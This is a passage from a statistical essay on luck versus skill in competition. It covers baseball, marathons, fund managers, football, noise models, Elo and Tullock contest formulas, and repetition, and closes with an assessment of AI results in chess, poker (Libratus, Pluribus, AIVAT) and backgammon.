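Other explanations concern the batting average as a measure. Since about 1920, many hitters have traded singles for home runs, and Palmer and Nelson both think this explains some of the change. Nelson also argues that home runs are now the better measure of skill, because a hitter needs luck to get a ball past the fielders if it stays in the park. Martin Jones, a mathematician at the College of Charleston, thinks specialisation by position lowered averages (College of Charleston, 2014). According to *Death of the .300 Hitter* (McAdam, 2026), only seven qualified hitters reached .300 in 2025, a number last seen in 1968. McAdam attributes this to faster and more varied pitching, the use of data to position fielders, and clubs' preference for power.

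These accounts explain lower averages, but not why the worst averages rose toward the league average in Gould's data. The change in style is still a serious problem for the test, because a narrower spread in a statistic that players care less about may not reflect a narrower spread of skill. The remedy is to repeat the test with a broader measure, as Palmer did with an index that adds how often a hitter reaches base to how many bases he gains per at-bat, relative to the league average. He also measured pitchers by the runs they allow, relative to the league. The skill shares below come from his figures for total variation and luck.

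| Measure | 1901–10 | 1941–50 | 2011–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batting average: skill spread (points) | 30 | 22 | 21 |
| Batting average: skill share | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Overall batting index: skill spread | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| Overall batting index: skill share | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Pitching index: skill spread | 23 | 16 | 17 |
| Pitching index: skill share | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Team wins: skill spread | 15.3 | 13.0 | 8.9 |
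| Team wins: skill share | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Every measure has a lower skill share today than in 1901–10, which supports the paradox over the whole century, but the timing of the fall differs. Batting averages and pitching converged before the 1940s and then stopped, while overall batting didn't converge until about 1980. A test starting in 1941 could therefore find a clear fall or none, depending on the measure. The skill share fell most steeply for team wins, but league rules such as the draft could have caused that without any change in the players.

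### Marathon times

Marathon times avoid the problem of changing opposition because they measure improvement directly. *Luck and Skill* (Stipp, 2013) reports a talk in which Mauboussin said that as marathon runners became faster, the time difference between the first and twentieth finishers shrank. We can therefore observe improvement and convergence separately.

The gap between first and twentieth also depends on how many people run. Among 200 runners whose ability follows a bell curve, the best is typically about 1.5 standard deviations ahead of the twentieth. Among 20,000 runners from the same curve, the gap is about 0.9. The leaders of the larger race are closer together, so luck matters more in deciding who wins, even though people in general haven't become more alike and nobody needs to be near a human limit. A test of whether a limit has narrowed the gap would compare runners at the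 same rank relative to the size of the field, such as the top 0.1 percent.

### Fund managers

In the same talk, Mauboussin extended the argument to investing. Professional investors used to trade against amateurs and now trade mostly against other well-equipped institutions. Weak competitors have left, as in Miceli's account of baseball, so the remaining ones should be more alike. Mauboussin pointed to a shrinking standard deviation of returns as evidence.

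Nelson, who sells investment research and so has an interest in stock picking, disputes this reading. He thinks funds have become alike because their managers are afraid to differ from the benchmark. He quotes Mauboussin's own book, which reports that the average "active share" of American funds fell from 75 percent in 1980 to about 60 percent in 2010. Active share is the part of a portfolio that differs from the benchmark. A fund that holds nearly the same stocks as its benchmark will earn nearly the same return, whatever its manager's ability.

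Arithmetic supports this objection. The earlier figures for funds were a skill spread of 1.25 percentage points a year and a luck spread of 5 points, which give a skill share of 0.06. If every manager then moves half the money into the index, the skill spread falls to 0.625 points and the luck spread to 2.5. The spread of returns halves, but the skill share stays at 0.06. The narrower spread that Mauboussin cites therefore can't show by itself that luck matters more. If moving money into the index caused the narrowing, the month-to-month volatility of each fund's return above its benchmark will fall in the same proportion as the spread between funds.

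The spread of fund returns also depends on how much stock returns vary. In years when stocks differ more, the gap between the best and worst funds is wider, because good and bad choices have larger consequences. Mauboussin and Callahan measure this variation by comparing the better half of stocks with the worse half. In 2019, the top half of the 1,000 largest American companies returned 52.2 percent on average and the bottom half 8.5 percent. A test that compares funds at two dates should therefore use years in which stock returns varied by a similar amount.

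Nelson also objects that active funds hold only about 15 percent of the American stock market, so their returns are weak evidence about investors in general. He suspects that skill differs more among the hedge funds, pension funds and households that own the rest, but offers no data. His objection limits the paradox to the fields where it has been tested, just as poker results apply only to the players in the sample.

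Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2014, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015) found that the active fund industry had become more skilled over time but had not performed better. They attribute this to the industry's growth, because the more money active managers have to invest, the harder it is for any one fund to beat its benchmark. They have strong evidence for this industry-wide effect, but weaker evidence that a fund's own size lowers its returns, which is the mechanism in Berk and Green's model. The effect of a fund's own size isn't statistically significant when they use methods that avoid bias.

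People often cite this result in support of the paradox, but it concerns the average level of skill, not the spread. If every manager improves by one percentage point a year and industry growth lowers each one's return by one point, neither average returns nor the spread changes, so luck's share stays the same. Pástor and colleagues also found that a typical fund's performance declines as it ages, which they attribute to the industry's growth. A fund's past record may therefore overstate its present edge even if the manager's ability hasn't changed.

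Barras, Scaillet and Wermers estimated that the proportion of skilled funds fell steeply after 1990, which is the closest thing to a test comparing funds at two dates. But they counted funds that beat the benchmark after fees, and that number can fall because fees or competition take away the gains, even if managers differ in skill as much as before. It remains plausible but unproven that skill has converged in investing.

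### What widens the spread of skill

Maimone and Yasseri, in *Football is becoming boring* (2019), found the opposite trend in European football. They analysed about 88,000 matches in 11 major leagues over 26 years with a model that predicts results from the network of earlier matches, and checked the model against bookmakers' forecasts. Games in the major leagues became more predictable, although the players were highly paid and motivated throughout. A more predictable match means the skill gap between the teams is larger relative to luck.

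Maimone and Yasseri suggest that money is the cause. Successful clubs earn more, buy better players and then win more. In a simple model, each year a team keeps a fraction *c* of its distance from the average, and transfers, injuries and new managers add a random change. The spread of team strength then settles at the size of the random change divided by √(1 − *c*²). Lopez and colleagues' estimate for American baseball and basketball, whose drafts help weak teams, implies that *c* is about 0.62, which makes the spread 1.3 times the random change. If rich clubs' spending raised *c* to 0.9, the spread would be 2.3 times the random change, or 80 percent wider, and individual players could still be becoming more alike in skill.

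In Palmer's figures, the skill spread of professional basketball teams rose from about 0.12 in win percentage in the 1950s to about 0.15 in 2010–16. The height and number of players may explain the rise. According to Nelson, Mauboussin treats basketball as an exception because its players must be very tall. Few people are that tall, so wider recruitment adds fewer good candidates than it does in baseball. Palmer adds that a basketball team has few players, so one star can change its results a great deal.

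In American football, luck's share of the standings fell even though the spread of skill didn't grow. By Palmer's figures, the skill spread in win percentage was about 0.16 in the 1950s and 0.15 in 2010–15, but the skill share of the standings rose from 0.53 to 0.58. Teams played about 12 games a season in the 1950s and 16 later, and luck cancels out more over a longer season. Comparing the skill spreads, or calculating both skill shares for the same number of games, separates the effect of season length from a change in the spread of skill.

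Open entry can also widen the spread among competitors, because newcomers are often weaker. Miceli expects this to happen when a league adds teams, and expects a similar effect from performance-enhancing drugs, which raise the level the best players can reach. But the effect of new teams can be small. In Gould's data, the only clear sign of baseball's expansion was a drop in the lowest averages.

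A new technique widens the spread between competitors when one of them adopts it first. Babe Ruth hit 54 home runs in 1920, almost 15 percent of the American League's total. José Bautista hit 54 in 2010, which was 2.4 percent. In Alter's list of the 20 home-run seasons that stood out most from their leagues, nine belong to Ruth and only one, Aaron Judge's in 2022, is from the last 90 years. Other hitters took about a decade to begin catching up with Ruth. How quickly rivals can copy an advantage will also matter for competing AI systems.

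## Calculating what a skill gap is worth under noise

The chance that one competitor beats another depends on the skill gap between them, the size of the noise, and whether the noise adds to each side's performance or replaces the contest with a coin toss. The skill share of their field isn't enough to calculate it.

### Additive noise

Suppose each side's performance on the day is its skill plus a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the better performance wins. We can call this additive noise. The difference between the two performances is equal on average to the skill gap. Its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The better side wins whenever the difference comes out above zero, which gives

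chance of winning = Φ(gap ÷ (σ√2))

Φ is the normal distribution function. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98, and any spreadsheet can calculate Φ.

The golfers who average 70 and 71 strokes differ by 1 stroke, with a σ of about 3. The better one wins Φ(1 ÷ 4.24) = Φ(0.24) = 59 percent of their rounds. Against the amateur who averages 90, the 70-stroke golfer's chance of winning is Φ(4.7), or one loss in about 800,000 rounds.

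The stronger competitor's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the skill gap to the noise. With a gap of σ, the stronger competitor wins 76 percent of the time, a figure also given in the documentation for trueskill, a Python package that rates players. With a gap of 3σ, the chance is 98 percent. If the noise doubles, these chances fall to 64 and 86 percent. A gap of 5σ still gives a 96 percent chance after the noise doubles, so under any fixed amount of additive noise, a large enough gap still makes the stronger competitor very likely to win.

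We rarely know σ, but we can use the formula to calculate the skill gap in units of σ from a win rate. A side that wins 90 percent of its matches must have a gap of √2 × 1.28σ ≈ 1.8σ, because Φ(1.28) is 0.90. If the organisers cut the match to a quarter of its length, the noise in the average doubles, and the same side should win only Φ(0.64) ≈ 74 percent of its matches.

When the two sides are not equally erratic, √(σ₁² + σ₂²) replaces σ√2 in the formula. If a side that trails by 3σ can triple its own noise without lowering its average, the favourite's chance of winning drops from 98 to 83 percent. This is why a losing team takes risks. Noise that affects both sides equally, such as steady rain, cancels out and should be left out of σ.

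The formula is also unreliable for very large gaps, because its estimates there depend on how often freak results occur. When the gap is small, the Elo formula gives nearly the same chances as the bell curve, with 200 points corresponding to about one σ. At a gap of 5σ, the favourite loses about one match in 5,000 under the bell curve and about one in 300 under the Elo formula. According to Cowan's *Paired comparisons for games of chance* (2023), even the Elo curve tends to overestimate the chances of players who are much stronger than their opponents. The world chess federation, FIDE, effectively treats any rating lead above 400 points as 400, so a player's expected score never exceeds about 0.91. This error can be checked by counting how often favourites with a predicted chance above 95 percent actually lose.

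### Coin-flip noise

Now suppose that a coin toss settles a fraction *q* of all contests, and the formula above applies only to the rest. The better side's chance becomes

chance of winning = (1 − *q*) × Φ(gap ÷ (σ√2)) + *q* ÷ 2

As the skill gap grows, Φ approaches 1 and the better player's chance of winning approaches its upper limit of 1 − *q*/2. Cowan illustrates this limit with a game that is sometimes chess and sometimes a coin toss. The world champion would beat Cowan and a rock equally often, and Cowan would beat the rock just as often.

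The table compares the two kinds of noise. The last two columns keep the original additive noise and add a coin toss in a fifth or a half of the contests.

| Skill gap | Additive noise σ | Additive noise 2σ | Coin settles 20% | Coin settles 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 64% | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| 1σ | 76% | 64% | 71% | 63% |
| 3σ | 98% | 86% | 89% | 74% |
| 5σ | >99.9% | 96% | 90% | 75% |
| 10σ | >99.9% | >99.9% | 90% | 75% |

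For closely matched competitors, doubling the additive noise has almost the same effect as deciding half the contests by coin flip. To tell the two kinds of noise apart, we therefore need results from lopsided pairings, no matter how many matches between near-equals we collect. At a gap of 5σ, 40 matches would produce one or two upsets with the doubled noise and about ten with the coin flips.

Professional leagues fail this test for coin-flip noise. In Ben-Naim and colleagues' model, the upset rate is fixed at *q*/2, so every team's long-run win percentage must lie between that rate and one minus it. For baseball, the range is 44 to 56 percent. The 2025 Colorado Rockies won 27 percent of their games, more than four standard deviations of luck below the minimum. Some baseball games may still come down to something like a coin toss, but a range that narrow can't account for the Rockies' record.

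### Why Elo ratings hide the cap

In the "50%-deterministic" game that Duersch and colleagues simulated, the better player wins 75 percent of matches by design, however large the skill gap. Elo ratings fitted to the game can overstate that player's chances. A player in the top 1 percent is rated about 244 and one in the bottom 1 percent −263, and this gap of 507 points converts to a winning chance of 94.9 percent rather than the true 75 percent.

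At a gap of one standard deviation (123 points), the ratings imply 67 percent, which is too low. The Elo formula reaches 75 percent at 191 points, so it underrates favourites with a smaller lead than that and overrates those with a larger one.

Elo overshoots because adding two rating gaps multiplies the odds. Suppose the best player beats a middling one at odds of 3 to 1, and the middling one beats the worst at 3 to 1. Elo then predicts that the best beats the worst at 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. In the simulated game, the best player's odds against the worst are still 3 to 1.

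The capped formula that Duersch and colleagues tried on "50%-chess" averages the usual Elo figure with 0.5. It lowered the predicted chance of a top-1-percent player against a bottom-1-percent player from an impossible 79.4 percent to 72.4 percent. In a real contest nobody knows the right mixture in advance, but we can estimate *q* by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts results best. We can check whether a correction is needed by sorting the matches by predicted chance. If there is a cap, small favourites will win more often than predicted and heavy favourites less often.

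Ratings can also mislead about skill gaps in games with no coin toss and no rock-paper-scissors cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent and A beats C 90 percent. Multiplying the odds from the first two matchups would predict that A beats C 57 percent of the time. Adding copies of the same players to the pool makes Elo's errors worse.

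*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can even put players in the wrong order. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time, while B beats C 95 percent of the time. When everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ranks players by total score. B scores 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 and A scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, so B gets the higher rating although A beats B more often than not. The safest estimate of a large gap therefore comes from direct matches between the two competitors, or between players very like them.

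### Repetition

If one contest is too noisy to show who is better, a series may not be. Suppose the better side wins each contest with probability *p*, independently of the others. Over *n* contests its share of wins averages *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). The better side comes out ahead if its share is above one half, so its margin of safety, in standard deviations, is

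*z* = (*p* − ½) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

and it comes out ahead with probability Φ(*z*). Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* − ½)²

For 75 percent confidence *z* is 0.674, for 95 percent it is 1.645 and for 99 percent it is 2.326.

| Chance of winning one contest | Contests for 75% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1,140 | 6,760 | 13,500 |
| 53.3% | 104 | 618 | 1,240 |
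| 55% | 45 | 268 | 536 |
| 60% | 11 | 65 | 130 |
| 75% | 1 | 8 | 16 |

Halving a small edge roughly quadruples the number of contests needed. The formula slightly underestimates this number for short series. When *p* is 75 percent, it gives 8 contests for 95 percent confidence, but the exact number is 9.

We can check the formula on two-player poker, where a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins 53.3 percent of matches. The formula gives 104 matches for 75 percent confidence, and Duersch and colleagues report 105.

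In *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) calculated how long the best poker players must play to have a 75 percent chance of being ahead of the worst, counting in hands rather than matches. They used data from cash games, which a player can leave after any hand, and ranked players who had played at least 1,000 hands by their results over six months. They then drew random hands that the top 1 percent and the bottom 1 percent had played in the next six months, and repeated the draw 25,000 times for each length of play. The top group was ahead 75 percent of the time after 1,471 hands, or about 19 to 25 hours at one table.

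The simulated results follow the same square-root law. If *z* is 0.674 at 1,471 hands and grows with the square root of the number of hands, the better players should be behind 48, 43, 29 and 4 percent of the time after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hands. The simulated figures were 47, 43, 29 and 4 percent.

The numbers 105 and 1,471 still aren't comparable. A match contains many hands, and the 105 matches separate players one standard deviation apart, while the 1,471 hands separate the best and worst 1 percent. Duersch and colleagues give a top-1-percent player a 67 percent chance of beating a bottom-1-percent one, so five matches are enough to separate them. When Potter van Loon and colleagues compared the best and worst 10 percent instead, they needed 6,512 hands. They also point out that their players mostly faced other opponents, not each other, and that skill would show sooner if strong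 players faced weak ones directly. A claim that skill outweighs chance after some number of repetitions is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the skill gap.

Repetition also overcomes coin-flip noise if each contest has its own coin, so a side can win a series more often than the cap allows it to win a single contest. With a cap of 75 percent, a side at the cap wins the majority of 25 independent contests 99.7 percent of the time. With a cap of 90 percent, it wins the majority of five contests more than 99 percent of the time.

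The independence is essential. If one coin toss settled all 25 contests at once, the chance of winning the series would be no better than the chance of winning one. Partial dependence lies in between. When the results of any two contests have a correlation of *r*, a series of *n* is worth only

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent contests. With *r* at 0.1, 25 contests are worth about seven, and the favourite at 75 percent wins the series about 94 percent of the time. An endless series would be worth only ten, which means about 97 percent. Potter van Loon and colleagues say that dependence between successive hands, which their simulation ignores, might make their figure of 1,471 too low. To detect dependence, split a long record into batches, such as days. If the batches differ more than independent contests would, the contests share some of their luck.

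The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same and that the better side can afford to keep playing. The first assumption is reasonable in poker, where Potter van Loon and colleagues found that differences between players stayed close to constant over time after correcting for measurement error. The second is less safe, because their better players were still behind after 1,000 hands in 29 percent of runs. A player who runs out of money at that point doesn't play long enough for skill to show.

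### Chains of steps

The better side can lose several contests in a series and still win it, but some tasks require every step to succeed. If a side succeeds at each step with probability *s* and the steps are independent, it completes all *m* steps with probability *s*ᵐ.

| Steps | Success at 0.9 a step | Success at 0.7 a step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 3.5 |
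| 10 | 35% | 2.8% | 12 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.08% | 152 |

As the chain gets longer, each side's chance of success falls, but the ratio between the two chances grows. The ratio is useful for comparing the sides, but whether a plan is likely to work depends on the chances themselves. If each side attempts the ten-step task once, both fail 63 percent of the time. When exactly one succeeds, it is the better side 95 percent of the time.

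Retries change these odds a great deal. If each side can notice a failed step and retry it once, the stronger side's chance of completing each step rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the weaker side's from 0.7 to 0.91. The stronger side then completes all ten steps 90 percent of the time and the weaker side 39 percent. If they can only restart the whole chain, the stronger side needs six attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and the weaker side needs 81. When predicting a long task, finding out whether failures are recoverable is more useful than refining the estimate of *s*.

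Failures that skill can't prevent do far more damage in a chain, where every step must succeed, than in a series. If each step has a 5 percent chance of failing no matter who attempts it, even a perfect competitor completes ten steps only 60 percent of the time and twenty steps 36 percent of the time.

The calculation is too pessimistic when the steps aren't independent. If a side that passes the first step will also pass the rest, its chance of finishing ten steps could be close to 90 percent instead of 35. In that case, failures cluster in a few attempts and the other attempts succeed at every step. The calculation is too optimistic if later steps are harder than the ones on which we measured *s*.

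### Large fields

Finishing first among many competitors is harder than beating any one of them. Suppose one competitor faces 99 rivals who are all equally skilled, everybody performs once, and the best performance wins.

| Skill gap over each rival | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of finishing first of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 76% | 8% |
| 3σ | 98% | 68% |
| 5σ | >99.9% | 99% |

With 99 rivals, the luckiest typically performs about 2.5σ above their usual level, and the favourite has to beat that performance. A skill gap of 5σ is still enough, so additive noise in a large field raises the gap needed but does not cap the chance of winning.

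In most real fields the best competitor has a much smaller lead. If the skill of 100 people follows a bell curve, the best is typically only 0.36 skill spreads ahead of the second best. In the field of golf professionals with a skill spread of 1 and a σ of 3, the best would beat the runner-up in 53 percent of rounds. The most skilled competitor in a large field therefore rarely comes first.

Knockout tournaments are short but unreliable, because the best team must win every round, while leagues need far more games. Ben-Naim and colleagues propose a compromise in which everyone plays a few preliminary games and only the top finishers advance to a long championship round. In their simulations of ten teams, this cut the number of games needed for the best team to win by more than a factor of ten. An organiser who wants to identify the best competitor should devote most of the games to the few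 who might be best.

### When resources stand in for skill

In many contests we know what each side spends, such as money, staff or computing power, but not its skill. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies such rivalries, usually relies on a formula from the economist Gordon Tullock. In the version that de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, use, sides with resources *x* and *y* have

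chance that *x* wins = *x*^γ ÷ (*x*^γ + *y*^γ)

The exponent γ measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. At γ = 0 the contest is a coin toss, and at γ = 1 each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call the range from 1 upwards "rich-rewarding" and the range below 1 "poor-rewarding". The labels can mislead, because the richer side is still the favourite when γ is between 0 and 1, though its chance of winning is smaller than its share of the resources.

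| γ | 3 times the resources | 10 times | 100 times | Multiple needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 56% | 61% | 3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 63% | 76% | 91% | 81 |
| 1 | 75% | 91% | 99% | 9 |
| 2 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 3 |

This formula is equivalent to a model with additive noise. One side's odds of winning are (*x* ÷ *y*)^γ, so the log odds are γ times the difference in log resources. That is the Elo formula with log resources in place of ratings, and at γ = 1, having ten times the opponent's resources is worth 400 points. *Inside the West Wing* (2022), a model of lobbying, derives the formula from random error. A decision-maker sees the evidence for and against a law, each with some error added, and picks the side that looks stronger. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya's survey of these functions found that the Tullock formula belongs to a family that can be derived from four kinds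 of theory, including random error.

For the type of random error that produces the formula, γ is about 1.28 divided by the standard deviation of the noise in log resources, so halving γ is the same as doubling the noise. The formula puts no cap below 100 percent on the chance of winning, but at γ = 0.1 a 90 percent chance requires so many resources that it is practically impossible.

We can estimate γ by dividing the logarithm of the winning odds by the logarithm of the resource ratio. If a side with four times the resources wins two contests in three, its odds are 2 to 1, and γ = ln 2 ÷ ln 4 = 0.5. With 16 times the resources, its odds should be 4 to 1, an 80 percent chance of winning. We should test the formula at a third ratio before relying on it. If the actual win rate levels off below 100 percent as the ratio grows, part of the contest is pure chance, and we can mix in a coin toss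 as before. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) uses the same mixture and finds that its main results about multi-battle contests still hold.

The formula assumes that only the ratio of resources matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared it with a version in which the difference matters. Suppose one contest has resources of 2 against 1 and another has 102 against 101. With γ = 1, the ratio version gives the richer side a 67 percent chance of winning the first and 50.2 percent the second, while the difference version gives it the same chance in both. A side with no resources can never win under the ratio version but has some chance under the difference version, so the ratio version is wrong for contests that unprepared entrants sometimes win.

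The Tullock formula extends to large fields. With γ = 1, as in *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A competitor that puts in ten times the effort of each of 99 rivals would beat any one of them 91 percent of the time but finish first in only about 9 percent of contests.

### The skill ceiling

Many tasks have a skill ceiling, the best performance that anyone could reach given what can be known and controlled. A competitor's skill advantage can't be larger than the opponent's distance from that ceiling. If the opponent is one σ below it, even a perfect competitor wins only 76 percent of the time.

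The ceiling on skill is rarely known, but it is for some small games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured AI programs at Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Because a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, the paper could set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale. A player rated −300 then has an expected score of 15 percent against a perfect opponent, and no future program can lower that score. A player rated −800 would score 1 percent.

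A ceiling and coin-flip noise both keep a competitor's win rate against a given opponent below 100 percent, but we can tell them apart by changing the opponent. Under a ceiling, the best competitor's win rate keeps rising as its opponents get weaker, as it does for the two Hex players. Under coin-flip noise, it stays at 1 − *q*/2 against every opponent far behind it, including the rock.

A competitor whose win rate has stopped improving may have reached the limit of one training method rather than the ceiling of the task. A new method could raise the win rate again, as Ruth's home runs did in baseball. Evidence for a true ceiling is stronger if competitors with very different methods stop improving at the same level, or if someone can prove that a level of play is perfect. The ceiling can also move when the rules change, for example when players switch to a larger board.

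### What to find out before predicting a result

1. How large is the skill gap compared with the noise? Take the win rate from direct matches, or from opponents very like the one in question, and convert it with the formula for additive noise.
2. Does the win rate level off in the most lopsided pairings? If it levels off at the same value against all weak opponents, *q* is twice the remaining chance of losing.
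3. How far below the skill ceiling is the weaker side? That distance limits the gap, whatever the stronger side does to improve.
4. How many contests count towards the result, and do they share their luck? Use the repetition formula with the number of independent contests, which may be much smaller than the number played.
5. Does the winner need a majority of contests, or does every step have to succeed? A cap of 75 percent nearly disappears over 25 contests, but over a chain of 25 steps it leaves a chance of less than one in a thousand.
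6. Can a side retry after a failure, and can it afford to? If one loss ends the contest, a long-run advantage may never show.
7. How many rivals are there, and does the competitor have to beat all of them or only one?
8. Can the weaker side make the contest noisier, shorten it or choose a different one? If so, a win rate from past contests is probably too high.
9. How long will the skill gap last? A win rate measured last year says little if rivals have copied the advantage since.

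## Reading AI results in games of chance

A report that an AI system has beaten humans at a game should state how large the edge was, how many trials it took to show, and whether the organisers removed any of the noise. A short match proves little even in chess, which has no dice or hidden cards. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. If half the games between two equal players are draws, a given player will finish ahead over six games about 39 percent of the time, so the score alone was weak evidence that Deep Blue was better.

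The edge has since become so large that match length hardly matters. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists chess and Go among the games in which programs have surpassed the best humans, and rating lists put the strongest chess programs several hundred Elo points above any human. With a 600-point lead, a program's expected score is 0.97 per game, so a human would get about three points from a hundred games. The exact figure is uncertain, because programs get these ratings mainly by playing each other and the Elo formula is unreliable for very large gaps.

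### Libratus

In poker, a strong player can lose for weeks. Players measure win rates in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. A strong professional wins about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

In January 2017, a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in that game. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and another $120,000 depended on their results. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the program at Carnegie Mellon University, report that Libratus won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of the four individually.

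The organisers also used duplicate deals. They paired the professionals and gave one member of each pair the cards that Libratus held against the other. A run of good cards therefore helped both sides equally, although luck still affected how each hand developed.

Brown and Sandholm give a *p*-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4 bb/100. We can convert these figures into the chance of being ahead after any number of hands:

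1. Divide the win rate by 100 to get the average win per hand, which is 0.147 big blinds.
2. Multiply the standard error per hand, 0.04, by the square root of the number of hands to get the standard deviation of a single hand. This is 0.04 × √120,000, or about 14 big blinds.
3. After *n* hands the lead averages 0.147 × *n*, with a standard deviation of 14 × √*n*, so the chance of being ahead is Φ(0.147 × √*n* ÷ 14).

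Pluribus, a later program also in the table, won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands in a six-player game where the standard deviation of a single hand's result was about 8.8 big blinds.

| Hands played | Chance that Libratus is ahead | Chance that Pluribus is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 71% |
| 100,000 | >99.9% | 96% |

A professional would therefore have learned almost nothing from an evening's play against Libratus. Even very long matches can be inconclusive. In 2015, an earlier program, Claudico, lost to professionals by more than 9 bb/100 over 80,000 hands. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) judged in *AIVAT* that this result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

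### Pluribus and the removal of luck

Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days in 2019, at a table with five professionals chosen each day from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report an adjusted win rate of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), with a standard error of 2.5. But Pluribus's unadjusted result was a loss of 7.0 bb/100, with a standard error of 8.8, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

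The two results differ because Brown and Sandholm adjusted for luck with AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Choose a way to estimate what each situation in a hand is worth to the program, for example from games the program has played against itself.
2. Whenever a card appears, take the average value over all the cards that could have appeared, subtract the value after the card that did, and add the difference to the result.
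3. Do the same for the program's own decisions. A good poker program chooses some of its actions at random, with probabilities that its builders know, so a lucky choice can be corrected like a lucky card.
4. Replace the result with the program's actual cards by an average over all the hands it could have held and played the same way. The opponents couldn't see its cards, so they would have acted no differently.

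Suppose the program and one opponent have each put 10 chips into the pot, with one card to come and no more betting. The program wins with 9 of the 44 remaining cards, so on average it will lose (35 × 10 − 9 × 10) ÷ 44 = 5.9 chips. If a winning card comes, the program gains 10 chips and the correction is −5.9 − 10 = −15.9. If a losing card comes, it loses 10 chips and the correction is −5.9 + 10 = +4.1. The adjusted result is −5.9 in both cases, so it doesn't depend on the luck of the last card.

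The method still gives the right average when the estimates are wrong. If the program's builders mistakenly value the winning position at 6 chips instead of 10, the adjusted results become −2.7 after a winning card and −6.7 after a losing one. Some noise remains, but the average over the 44 cards is still −5.9 because the corrections always average to zero.

In test matches between programs, Burch and colleagues adjusted the results for luck, which cut the standard deviation of a hand from 13.0 big blinds to 4.0 and the number of hands needed by a factor of about ten. For Pluribus, the adjustment cut the standard error from 8.8 to 2.5, so its 10,000 hands were as informative as about 124,000 unadjusted ones, roughly the length of the Libratus match. Some noise remains because nobody knows the probabilities with which the humans chose their actions.

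*Playing the Player* (2025) objects that the baseline for the adjustment came from a stronger version of Pluribus's own algorithm, so the tool measured how closely Pluribus followed an ideal version of itself. The proof by Burch and colleagues answers most of this objection, since a poor baseline adds noise but favours neither side. The proof holds, however, only if researchers fix the estimates before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm instead tuned the estimates to the published Pluribus hands until the results appeared to show, with overwhelming statistical significance, that every player had won, and then that every player had lost. They say the original Pluribus analysis was correct. But without access to the program's probabilities, their best estimate from the public data was a loss of 2.2 bb/100 with a standard error of 7.5, which is too imprecise to show whether Pluribus won or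 lost.

The losing chip count is weak evidence against Pluribus. A player with its estimated edge would be behind after 10,000 hands 29 percent of the time, and would lose as much as Pluribus did about 9 percent of the time. The adjusted result is only modest evidence, because a win rate of 4.8 bb/100 with a standard error of 2.5 is compatible with a true edge from about zero to 10 bb/100. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost by 3.2 bb/100 on average, with a standard error of 1.5. If Pluribus were no better than the humans, luck would produce two results this good only about once in 500 attempts. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better, but the size of its edge remains uncertain.

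### Backgammon and games of hidden information

Programs have played backgammon better than humans for decades, but a single match is weak evidence of who is better. In 1979, BKG 9.8, a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon, beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. Berliner analysed the games afterwards and concluded that Villa had played better but the program had rolled better dice.

In the online matches that Duersch and colleagues rated, a top-1-percent backgammon player beat a bottom-1-percent one only 69 percent of the time. A program with that large a lead over a human champion would still lose nearly a third of such matches, and it would need to play about 16 to have a 95 percent chance of winning more than it lost. Backgammon players avoid this problem by using a strong program to estimate how much worse each move is than the best one. This removes the dice from the comparison,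 but it can't show that the program is better than the players, because it assumes the program's estimates are correct.

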